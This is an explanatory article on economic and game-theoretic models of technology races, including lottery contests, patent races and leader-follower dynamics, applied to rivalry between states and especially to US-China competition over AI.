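# Economic Models of Races for Technological Leadership Between Rival States

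## What makes technological rivalry a race

Economic models of races for technological leadership are mathematical accounts of how rivals spend money, talent and time when each gains from being ahead of the other. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces the literature to Loury (1979) and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who studied firms competing to make the same invention when only the first to succeed profits. An older tradition comes from the English mathematician and physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who wrote equations for how two countries arm against each other. Economists and political scientists now draw on both to study states that compete over artificial intelligence (AI), especially the United States and China.

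A technological rivalry is a race, in the sense these models need, when three conditions hold together:

1. The rivals spend something scarce, such as money, computing power or the time of skilled people.
2. What each one gets depends on the order of arrival or on its position relative to the other, and not only on what it achieves itself.
3. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, or on what it expects the other to do.

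A race does not need a finish line. Some races end when the first to arrive takes a prize. Others have no end point, and each rival's income at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with the other's. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that earn this kind of ongoing profit.

### Four cases

Two firms competing for one patent meet all three conditions. Each pays for laboratories and staff, the patent office gives the exclusive right to only one of them, and how much each should spend depends on how hard the other is trying.

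The Moon landing also meets the definition. The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily, most of the prestige went to whoever landed people first, and each government took the other's rockets into account when it set its own budget. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that the word "race" may have suited this case because it had a clear end point, but argue that AI competition is not a race because it has none. That is a fair criticism of politicians who talk of winning, but the economic definition doesn't require an end point, since rewards that depend on relative position can satisfy the second condition without one. A more serious objection is their argument that AI knowledge leaks so fast that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards. If so, the second condition would fail with or without an end point.

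Two states building up missiles are in an arms race, in which the stock each side holds is what counts. In Richardson's equations, a country's stock x changes each year by ky − ax + g, where y is the rival's stock, k is how strongly the country reacts to it, a is the restraint imposed by cost, and g is a standing grievance. If each country adds 0.2 missiles a year for every one its rival holds, gives up 0.3 for every one of its own, and adds 10 out of grievance, both stocks settle at 100. If the reaction rises from 0.2 to 0.4, they grow without limit. Richardson's countries follow a rule and do not calculate. Game theorists later replaced the rule with a choice, as the third condition requires.

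Political scientists often use "arms race" even more strictly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which military spending in two or more countries grows abnormally fast because of military competition rather than domestic reasons. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre finds that military AI fails this test because the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research for defence in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Although this figure is a share and not a growth rate, it supports his conclusion for that year, because doubling the sum would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent.

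None of this rules out another kind of race. The word "arms" is doubtful for AI because private companies supply most of the investment and little of it goes into weapons, but Scharre thinks that countries may well be in a technology race to adopt AI across their industries. For both kinds of race, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) asks whether the competition is reciprocal or two countries are modernising side by side. Two armies that buy the same drones for separate reasons do not meet the third condition, however much they spend.

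Electricity is the hardest of the four to classify. If electrifying its factories costs a country 40 and brings 100 in extra output, it gains 60 whether or not its neighbour does the same, so it has no reason to hurry because of the neighbour. Ordinary market competition is similar, in that a wheat farmer competes with thousands of others but no single one of them affects what the farmer should plant. But a government that fears its neighbour also cares about relative strength, which general-purpose technologies have shifted enormously. Between 1830 and 1890, as Scharre recounts, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by 7 percent in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Hostile states can therefore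 have reason to race for a technology that friendly states would adopt at their own pace.

### The basic vocabulary

A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to one player after costs. A firm that spends 30 on a patent worth 100 has a payoff of 70 if it wins and minus 30 if it loses.

A *strategy* is a plan that covers every situation the player might meet. For example, a player might plan to spend 10 a year, double that if the rival builds a prototype, and quit if the rival files first. Spending 10 this year is a single move within that strategy.

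An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no rival gains by departing alone. Let two firms compete for a prize of 100, and let each one's chance of winning equal its share of their total spending. (A formula that turns efforts into chances is a *contest function*.) Some best replies under this formula are:

| If the rival spends | The best reply is to spend |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 |
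| 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

In equilibrium each firm spends 25, because only then is each firm's spending the best reply to the other's. Each expects 50 − 25 = 25. If both spent 5, each would expect 45. But a firm whose rival spends 5 can raise its expected payoff to about 60 by spending about 17, so an arrangement to spend 5 each does not hold.

In some races, the direction of the best choice is the same whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from further development, each firm prefers to keep going regardless. These cases are borderline under the third condition, but they still count as races because a firm with a competitor close behind has at least as strong a reason to push on as a monopolist would.

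*Discounting* lowers the value of later payoffs. At a rate of 5 percent a year, a payoff of 100 in ten years is worth about 61 today.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes how the classic patent race model uses it. Each firm makes a single investment, which fixes its hazard rate of discovery h, and its chance of success by time t is 1 − e^(−ht). More investment raises h, with diminishing returns. If h is 0.2 a year, the firm has an 18 percent chance of success within one year and a 63 percent chance within five. Because the hazard rate is constant, past effort does not improve a firm's chances. After nine years of searching, a firm is no closer to discovery than one that started yesterday, so no firm is ever ahead or behind in these first models. Later models, by Fudenberg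 and colleagues in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987, let firms observe each other's progress and respond to it.

A firm's expected value from the race, before costs, is a·v/(a + b + r), where a is its hazard rate, b is its rival's hazard rate, r is the discount rate and v is the value of the patent. If a = 0.2, b = 0.1, r = 0.05 and v = 100, the expected value is about 57 for the stronger firm and 29 for the weaker one. If the firms are so patient that r is close to zero, and each unit of spending adds the same amount to the hazard rate, each firm's expected value is roughly v times its share of total spending, and that share is the contest function used above.

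The same example shows why a race can waste money. *Distributional Competition* (2026) attributes the problem to a firm valuing the whole prize, whereas society values only the speed-up compared with what the other firms would have achieved anyway. If the invention is also worth 100 to society, the stronger firm working alone would deliver an expected 80. With the weaker firm in the race, the total is 86. Society gains 6 from the weaker firm's entry, but that firm expects to receive 29, of which 23 is at its rival's expense.

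A hazard can also be the chance of a disaster, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster ends all profits for both firms. This hazard reduces the present value of future profits exactly as impatience does. At a 5 percent discount rate, a profit of 100 ten years from now is worth 61 today. Adding a 5 percent yearly hazard of disaster lowers that to 37.

*Backward induction* means working out the last decision first and reasoning back from it. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to stop developing a risky technology. If both stop, each gets 5, and if both continue, each gets 2. If only one stops, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. When they choose simultaneously, both stopping and both continuing are equilibria, although each gets less if both continue. Now suppose the second laboratory sees the first one's choice before making its own. It will stop if the first has stopped, because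 5 is more than 4, and continue if the first has continued, because 2 is more than 1. The first laboratory therefore faces a choice between 5 and 2, and it stops. Fudenberg and Koh use a longer version of this reasoning to show that rational firms which see each other's decisions immediately will not push the technology past a definite threshold. They note that the model may also apply to nations, such as the United States and China.

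### When the players are states

Applying these models to states instead of firms changes the nature of the prize. A patent gives its owner a court-enforced exclusive right, generally for twenty years from filing, but a state that reaches a technology first has no such right against other states. Its lead lasts as long as secrecy, skill or industrial capacity keeps its rival from copying the technology, so the value of the prize depends partly on what both states do after one of them has won it.

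The payoff is also harder to specify for states than for companies, which can measure their winnings in money. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a research group's summary of a 2025 article, describes countries' economic and security interests as mixed with a desire for status. The pursuit of security can create what political scientists call the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas spurred Germany's interest in it, and the outcome was more suffering on both sides and no significant military advantage for either. Unlike a patent race, which ends with an invention, a security dilemma can leave both states worse off than they started, even without counting the money they spent.

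Governments also have more options than firms. A firm in a patent race decides mainly how much to spend, and the law forbids most of the more aggressive alternatives. A government can subsidise its own industry, cut off a rival's trade, steal its designs, strike its data centres or offer it a treaty. Treaties are hard to enforce because no authority stands above states. When automated trading made stock markets unstable, as Scharre points out, regulators could impose automatic halts on every trader at once. States have to arrange such measures among themselves and check each other's compliance. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman to explain why this checking often fails. Inspection close enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, and a state may prefer an arms race to that exposure. The problem is worst where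 civilian and military uses look alike, as they do in AI, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

A state is also not a single decision-maker. Players in the simulation games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) produced races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. The purely corporate races arose especially when governments left companies broad freedom and ignored the risks. A model that gives "the United States" a single level of effort therefore adds up the decisions of several firms, each trying to beat the others as well as the foreign rival. How a country's industry is divided can matter in itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources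 among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

Most recent models of state rivalry are concerned with the competition between the United States and China over AI. The US government openly describes this competition as a race. The White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson collect statements from senators and cabinet members who cite China as a reason to regulate lightly or move fast. China's position is less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the third condition holds more firmly for the United States than for China, although American acceleration could change that, because each round of investment gives the other side new evidence that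 the race is real. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Within a week, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

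## The prize for being first

A rival decides how much to spend on a race by comparing what it gets if it wins with what it gets if it loses. The difference is its *stake*. Rivals have little reason to race for even an enormously valuable technology if whoever comes second gets nearly all of the benefit too, but they can spend heavily on a much less valuable one if the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

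### A contest that works like a lottery

The *lottery contest* uses the contest function introduced earlier, in which a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if each unit of spending bought one ticket. The literature on it goes back to a version the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980.

Let the winner receive W and the loser L, so that the stake is S = W − L. A rival that spends x against an opponent who spends y expects

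L + S·x/(x + y) − x.

If a state spends x and its rival spends y, one more unit of spending raises the state's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², which is worth S·y/(x + y)². The state should keep spending until this gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Identical rivals spend the same amount, so y = x and the gain is S/(4x), which equals 1 when x = S/4. Each side therefore spends a quarter of the stake and expects a net payoff of L + S/4. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010) obtain this result as a special case of a broader model in *A generalized Tullock contest* and show that the symmetric equilibrium is unique.

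| Winner gets | Loser gets | Stake | Each spends | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 100 | −50 | 150 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 10 | 970 |

The first row shows the earlier contest for a prize of 100, where the loser got nothing. In the second, diffusion lets the loser copy enough to get 60, and spending falls by more than half even though the winner still gets 100. In the last row, the winner's reward is ten times larger, but this does not change spending as long as the loser still gets only 40 less.

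When the loser suffers 50, each rival spends 37.5 and expects to lose 12.5 overall. Both would be better off if neither raced, because each would then stay at zero. But a rival that drops out while the other keeps spending is certain to lose 50, so it is rational for each to stay in the race.

The table treats the loser's payoff as fixed, but in practice the amount the loser can copy may depend on how much the winner spent. Chowdhury and Sheremeta model this as a spillover from the winner's spending to the loser. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets back one unit for every unit the winner spent, each rival spends 20 instead of 25 and expects a net payoff of 40 instead of 25. Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare this to research contests in countries that do not protect property rights, where a firm has good reason to leave the research to others. If winner and loser benefit equally from each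 other's spending, each rival still spends 25, because the spillover doesn't change how much more the winner gets than the loser.

### Patent races

Effort in the lottery contest affects only who wins, while effort in a patent race also affects when the invention arrives, so some of the spending in a patent race is useful. Even so, patent races are strategically equivalent to Tullock's contest under certain conditions, according to a proof by Baye and Hoppe that Chowdhury and Sheremeta cite.

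Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed the model already described, in which a single payment at the start fixes each firm's hazard rate of discovery. In the same symbols as before, with x for the payment, the firm's expected profit is

v·a/(a + b + r) − x.

Rivals appear in this formula only through b, which is now the sum of all their hazard rates. A larger b makes it more likely that a rival will finish first, and the firm can't recover its payment whether or not it wins.

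Suppose the patent is worth 100, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a payment of x gives a firm a hazard rate of √(x/1200), so that quadrupling the payment doubles the rate. In equilibrium, two firms each pay 12 and have a hazard rate of 0.1. The discovery takes five years on average, and each firm expects a profit of 28. If the firms agreed to maximize their joint profit, each would pay about 5. The discovery would then take 7.7 years on average, and each firm would expect a profit of 31.

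So the race makes the firms finish too early as well as spend too much. Getting the invention 2.7 years sooner is worth less to them than the extra 14 they pay for it together. As before, each firm pays partly to improve its chances at the other's expense. Loury showed that this holds for any number of rivals. A third firm in the example would lower each payment to about 10, raise the total from 24 to 30 and cut the average wait to 3.6 years. Loury also found that when small research programmes are inefficient, more firms enter than is socially optimal, and they keep entering until competition has removed all the profit.

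Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. Their firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost that stops when anyone makes the discovery. More rivals now lead each firm to spend more, the reverse of Loury's result. A programme that costs 10 a year comes to 50 if the race lasts five years but 36 if faster rivals end it after 3.6, so competition makes intensive research cheaper as well as less likely to win. Loury's finding that free entry leaves firms with research programmes below the most efficient size also depends on his cost assumption. Under either assumption, each firm invests more than is best for the group and too many firms enter. For rivalry between states, Lee and Wilde's assumption is probably better when the main expense is salaries and electricity, and Loury's when it is a plant or data centre that has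 to exist before the work begins.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz, also in 1980, studied the same kind of competition. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, classes their work, along with Loury's and Lee and Wilde's, as static models, in which each firm chooses its level of investment once. More recently, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds on this work to study AI laboratories, and separates the effect of the contest from the effects of discounting and the danger each laboratory imposes on the others.

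The result that firms overspend depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Reinganum gave the imitator a payoff and found that raising it lowers every firm's research effort. Firms still do some research even when imitation pays as well as invention, because a firm that waits may find that nobody ever makes the discovery.

Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, analyses a race between two firms that pay running costs, as in Lee and Wilde's model. When the winner takes everything, discovery takes an average of three years, compared with 5.9 if the firms coordinated. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, both firms get the full reward, so each holds back in the hope that the other will pay for the research. Discovery then takes 6.9 years, compared with 3.9 if they coordinated.

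Firms overspend if continuing the race is worth more to them than the loser's payoff, and underspend if it is worth less. With Doraszelski's numbers, the two tendencies cancel out when the winner gets about 68 percent of the total reward and the loser about 32 percent. A government that could set these shares, for example through patent law, could make private firms race at the right speed. It can also change the stakes for its own firms by subsidising a national champion. But no one can set the shares for two rival governments.

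In these models, "too early" means too early for the rivals themselves, though customers may still benefit. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovating firm. If AI resembles those innovations, third countries might gain from a race in which both rivals lose money, unless the speed creates dangers.

### When states care about relative gains

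A firm normally cares about a rival's success only because it affects the firm's own profits. States often care directly about how their power compares with a rival's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes this to the lack of a central authority above states, which leads each to try to preserve its relative power because threats can appear without warning and help may not come.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ (psi) is the "rivalry coefficient". At ψ = 0 the state ignores its rival, and at ψ = 1 it cares only about the gap between them. Catalini and colleagues argue that because ψ is positive, a state that pauses to make its AI safer loses relative security if its rival races on, and that this pushes both towards the lowest workable level of safety.

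The formula supports a somewhat weaker claim. One more unit of a state's own capability adds one unit of security whatever the value of ψ, so a pause that reduces its capability by one unit lowers its security just as much at ψ = 0 as at ψ = 1. If each state's capability depends only on its own spending, raising the weight ψ makes both states feel less secure but does not change their spending.

The weight does raise spending when the two states compete for something only one of them can have. Suppose the winner gains capability worth V and the loser gains none. The winner's payoff is V and the loser's is −ψV, so the stake is (1 + ψ)V and each state spends (1 + ψ)V/4 in the lottery contest. With V = 100 and ψ = 0.5, the loser's payoff is −50 and each state spends 37.5. These numbers match those of the race that both sides regret, although here the winner does the loser no harm. More generally,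 each state expects (1 − 3ψ)V/4, which is negative once ψ exceeds one third, and both states would then be better off if the technology did not exist.

Diffusion reduces the stake. If the loser can copy enough to obtain capability worth D, the stake becomes (1 + ψ)(V − D). With V = 100, D = 60 and ψ = 0.5, that is 60, compared with 40 for rivals that ignore each other's gains. Rivalry therefore raises the stake unless the loser can copy everything. But it can also reduce research spending. If the rival gains half a unit of capability for every unit a state builds, then at ψ = 0.5 each unit is worth only 0.75 to the state that built it. A rivalrous state has less reason than an indifferent one to fund research that leaks, and more reason to keep its results secret.

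### Is AI leadership winner-takes-all?

Models of the AI race tend to represent the prize for being first with one number. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so the stake, or the difference between winning and losing, is W. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The follower gets a share S of the resulting market, and S is near zero under the paper's winner-takes-all assumption. If S were 0.3 and the market were worth 100, the leader would get 70 and the follower 30, so the stake would be 40, compared with 100 if S were zero.

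A state that misjudges this number can end up much worse off. Suppose two states believe that the loser will suffer a loss of 50, when leaked knowledge would actually leave it with 60. Each spends 37.5 and ends up with 42.5 on average, where a correct estimate would have given it 70. If only one state makes this mistake and its rival spends 10, it ends up about 16 worse off than if it had estimated correctly. The opposite mistake does the same damage. A state that counts on leaks and spends 10, when defeat would actually mean a loss of 50 and its rival spends 37.5, also does about 16 worse than it could have. The lottery contest therefore doesn't support the idea that assuming the highest stake is always safer.

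A race is winner-takes-all only if the second-best system is nearly worthless. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed by Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, doubts that this is true for most uses of AI. He compares AI models to cars whose top speed keeps rising from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. His exceptions are cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research, where the second-best system may fail. On this view, being first matters little in most of the economy but a great deal in the few areas that governments worry about most, so Furman's argument is stronger against commercial racing than against military racing.

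Another premise is that customers get locked in. Search engines and social networks came close to winner-takes-all because people needed to use the same ones as everyone else. Furman points out that a person who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and that switching between them has been fairly easy. Arbel and Tokson also find few such network effects in AI, and note that laboratories change places on the leaderboards from month to month. Furman adds that the companies' valuations and capital spending suggest an expectation that the winner will take most of the market, which he considers far from certain. If that expectation is wrong, the companies are overspending in the way the lottery contest describes.

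The leader must also be able to keep what it has learned. Arbel and Tokson's best example of this difficulty is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Furman expects copying in both directions. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades, because these depend on huge investment and on manufacturing skill that nobody can download. This concession is important because AI runs on such chips. The prize for being first could therefore be small in models but large in the hardware they run on, and Arbel and Tokson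 themselves suggest that a sustainable lead would come from chips, data centres and power generation.

The loser ends up below zero, as in the lottery contest with a stake of 150, only if the winner can use its lead against the loser. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, much of which is not connected to any network. But the possibility of such a defeat can affect a government's spending even if the government thinks it unlikely. If the loser has a 10 percent chance of losing 500 and otherwise loses nothing, its expected payoff is −50.

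A further premise is that whoever invents the technology first also wins everything that follows from it. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, reject this by splitting the competition into five races:

- to innovate, which is the race for AGI;
- to integrate AI into national security organisations;
- to integrate it into the economy;
- to supply the world with chips, data centres and technical standards;
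- to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety.

Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead in the first race, innovation, and consider its position in the others far more precarious. China, for example, installs more industrial robots than any other country. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues make the related point that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. If Kahl and Mitre are right, a state that treats AGI as the whole prize will overspend on invention and neglect adoption. The races are not entirely separate, however, since a large enough lead in innovation could help a state in the next three. The race to the bottom has no prize, and Kahl and Mitre include it as one to avoid.

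Späth (2026) takes the opposing view in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs. He argues that most states can get by without building frontier models, because freely available ones catch up with the best within three to six months. But for the United States and China, he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" and describes being second as a loss that compounds over time.

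Späth's two claims are hard to reconcile, because free models that catch up within six months are as available to China as they are to Austria. His case for a high stake therefore has to rest on advantages that copying can't provide. He puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent, and cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 people are able to advance the frontier. He also warns that this catching up is a pattern from the recent past and could end if developers found a way to stop others from copying their models. But unequal resources only explain why one side is ahead. They don't explain why the harm of coming second should grow each year. For that to happen, being ahead has to help the leader pull further ahead, most plausibly through AI that improves AI. Arbel and Tokson reply that such a lead would last only if the returns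 were exponential, and that diminishing returns are the norm in technology.

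## How being ahead or behind changes effort

A leader can pull further ahead without a special technical advantage if the follower stops trying. Static patent race models leave this out. In most of the later models, which let rivals respond to each other's progress, the leader spends more than the follower, and both spend most when they are level. A few models give different results, so a prediction about a real rivalry depends on which assumptions fit it.

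### Five effects that are easy to confuse

The *discouragement effect* happens when a follower reduces its effort because its chance of winning has become small. Suppose that spending 10 more raises a rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points in a close race, but by only 5 points when it is far behind. If its stake is 100, the extra spending is worth 20 in the close race but only 5 when it is far behind, so it spends the extra 10 only in the close race.

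*Preemption* means acting earlier than one otherwise would, to stop a rival from acting first. If a market can support only one chip factory, a company may build years before demand justifies it to keep its competitor out. Preemption is the early mover's action, and discouragement is the effect on the rival that often makes preemption work.

*Leapfrogging* happens when a follower overtakes the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, use the word only when the follower passes the leader in accumulated progress. A follower that is still less likely to win but makes the final discovery by luck has not leapfrogged. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, apply the idea to countries in a theory of why technological leadership moves between them.

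The *replacement effect* reduces the incentive to innovate for an incumbent, a firm that already sells a successful product, while the *efficiency effect* increases it. Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year and would earn 100 with a better product. If an outsider invents that product first, the outsider will earn 50 and the incumbent's profit will fall to 20.

If nobody is close to the invention, the incumbent gains only 40 by making it, because the new product replaces one of its own. The outsider has nothing to replace and gains 50. This is the replacement effect, also called the Arrow effect. But if the outsider is about to succeed, the incumbent will earn 100 if it invents first and 20 if the outsider does, so its stake is now 80, against 50 for the outsider. This is the efficiency effect. The incumbent has more to lose from the outsider's entry than the outsider has to gain, because one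 firm alone earns 100 and two competing firms earn only 70 between them.

The efficiency effect is prominent in Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 model because someone is certain to get the patent and only the winner is in doubt. In Reinganum's 1983 model, the date of discovery is uncertain, so an incumbent that holds back may keep its old profit for years. If the new product also makes the old one worthless, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, whichever firm wins. The efficiency effect then disappears, and the incumbent invests less than the outsider. The same reasoning suggests that a state with a dominant navy will be slow to develop a weapon that makes navies obsolete, until it believes a rival is about to build one.

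### A best-of-three race

Discouragement appears even when the rivals are equally capable and value winning equally. Suppose each round is a lottery contest, and the first rival to win two rounds receives a prize V. Backward induction starts with the deciding round.

When each rival has won one round, the next round decides the race. Both have a stake of V, so each spends 0.25V and expects a net payoff of 0.25V.

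At one win to none, the leader gets V if it wins the round. If it loses, the score is level and it expects 0.25V, so its stake in this round is 0.75V. The follower expects 0.25V if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 0.25V. Call the two stakes S and T, and the amounts spent x and y. Applied to each rival, the earlier condition for the best level of spending gives

S·y/(x + y)² = 1 and T·x/(x + y)² = 1.

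The rivals therefore spend in proportion to their stakes, x/y = S/T, and x = S²T/(S + T)², so the leader spends 9/64 V and the follower 3/64 V. From this point on, the leader expects a net payoff of 43/64 V and the follower 1/64 V.

At the start, winning the first round makes a rival the leader and losing it makes it the follower. The stake is the difference between those two positions, 42/64 V, and each rival spends a quarter of that, or about 0.164V. With V = 100, the amounts are:

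| Score | Leader spends | Follower spends |
|---|---|---|
| No wins yet | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| One win to none | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| One win each | 25 | 25 |

(In the rows where the score is level, there is no leader and both rivals spend the same.)

Effort peaks when the rivals are level near the end. Only a quarter of these races reach that point, because the leader wins the second round three times out of four. A rival that loses the first round has one chance in eight of taking the prize.

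The follower tries less because it gains little by drawing level. Once each rival has one win, the two will together spend half the prize fighting over it. The leader therefore loses 75 if the follower catches up, but the follower gains only 25. This is much like the efficiency effect, since in both cases the side that is ahead is defending value that competition would destroy.

Now suppose the loser also suffers a penalty of 50, which neither side can avoid by quitting. Every stake rises by half, and so does all the spending. At one win to none, the leader spends 21.1 and the follower 7.0. Because both sides increase their effort in the same proportion, the ratio is still 3 to 1 and the follower's chance of taking the prize is still one in eight.

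Fear of losing can cancel the discouragement of being behind only if the follower fears losing more than the leader does. Suppose the leader would suffer no penalty for losing, while the follower would suffer a penalty of 100. The follower's stake is then 200 and the leader's is 100, and when the leader is ahead by one win to none, each spends 22.2. In this contest, a follower must care twice as much about the outcome to match the leader's effort. A government that thinks defeat would be ruinous may therefore keep racing from behind, but only if its rival does not feel the same way.

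### When a tiny lead ends the race

In some models, discouragement is much stronger. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in 1983 that the smallest possible head start can be enough to keep a rival out altogether. They called this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a tiny quantity. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience, and its only choices are to stay in the race or leave for good. The market can support only one research programme.

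For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, research costs 10 a year, there is no discounting, and a firm's hazard rate rises by 0.02 with each year of experience. A firm working alone needs 8.9 years on average and expects a profit of about 11. If two firms start together and neither quits, the discovery takes 6.3 years on average, and each firm expects to lose about 13.

If one firm starts a month before the other, the later firm never enters, even though it would have a better than 49 percent chance of winning if both stayed in. Each firm's prospects improve with experience, and after about a year and a half it would expect to break even from then on. The earlier firm reaches this point first, while its rival still expects a loss. After that, the earlier firm will not quit, so its rival must. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the later firm stays out and avoids a year and a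 half of costs.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for a race in which progress doesn't depend on luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect its behaviour only in the first stage. Their model also lets the rivals differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they make progress, and these differences help determine who wins. A follower can therefore overcome a rival's head start if it values the prize much more or is much more efficient.

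Taken literally, these models predict very few long races, because one side should give up almost as soon as it falls behind. Fudenberg and colleagues regarded this as an extreme case and looked for what would keep a follower in the race. They concluded that it needs a realistic hope of becoming the favourite. Without that hope, even a firm with a 49 percent chance of winning would drop out.

A follower can have such hope when the race has more than one stage, as when firms must make a preliminary invention before they can start on the final design. A firm with less experience may be lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which can put it so far ahead that the former leader quits. Depending on costs and rewards, the follower may stay out from the start, compete for a limited time, or keep going unless the leader finishes the first stage early. It may limit its time because a lucky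 breakthrough is worth most when it comes soon. After a certain date, the leader has so much experience that it would carry on even if the follower made the preliminary invention first.

### How luck keeps the follower in

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which luck affects progress and rivals respond to each other along the way. The follower no longer has to quit at once. In the paper's main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. The best-of-three race follows the same pattern.

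Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, obtained similar results by adding one intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's patent race. Each firm must complete two stages of equal difficulty, and it can change its hazard rate at any time by changing its spending. Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent, and a hazard rate of h costs 1 + 100h² a year. The equilibrium is then:

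| Position | Hazard rate per year | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 0.19 each | 4.5 each |
| One firm ahead | Leader 0.25, follower 0.13 | Leader 7.3, follower 2.7 |
| Both in the second stage | 0.36 each | 13.7 each |

If the follower catches up, the leader nearly doubles its spending and the follower increases its own fivefold. Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always outspends the follower, and that both speed up when the race becomes level. They could not prove whether a firm speeds up or slows down when it first takes the lead. Being closer to the prize gives it a reason to speed up, but its rival is also less of a threat. In most of their simulations the leader sped up, as in the table, but in the best-of-three race it eases off slightly, from 16.4 to 14.1.

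The follower reduces its spending in every simulation, but in one constructed example it speeds up in response to the leader's greater speed. Falling behind therefore usually, but not always, reduces a competitor's effort.

A follower gives up if drawing level is worth less than the least it could cost. In the example, drawing level is worth 28.8 and costs at least 20, so the follower stays. Each firm's spending includes a fixed cost of 1 a year, however hard it works. If that doubles to 2, drawing level is worth 27.2 and costs at least 28.3, so the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. The leader, left alone, then goes slightly slower than it did at the start. A rival is therefore more likely to drop out of a race that requires huge installations than one that requires a few good researchers.

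Grossman and Shapiro also asked whether the leader might sell its first-stage results to the follower. This saves the follower from repeating the work, but it puts both firms in the position where they spend most. With the lower fixed cost, the two firms together would be worth 58 after such a deal and 52 without it, so they could agree on a price. With the higher fixed cost, their combined value would be higher if the follower quit. Sharing or leaking knowledge can therefore intensify a race by making it closer.

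### Races that never finish

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models an endless race between two firms whose profits depend on the technological gap between them. A follower cannot leapfrog the leader and has to draw level first.

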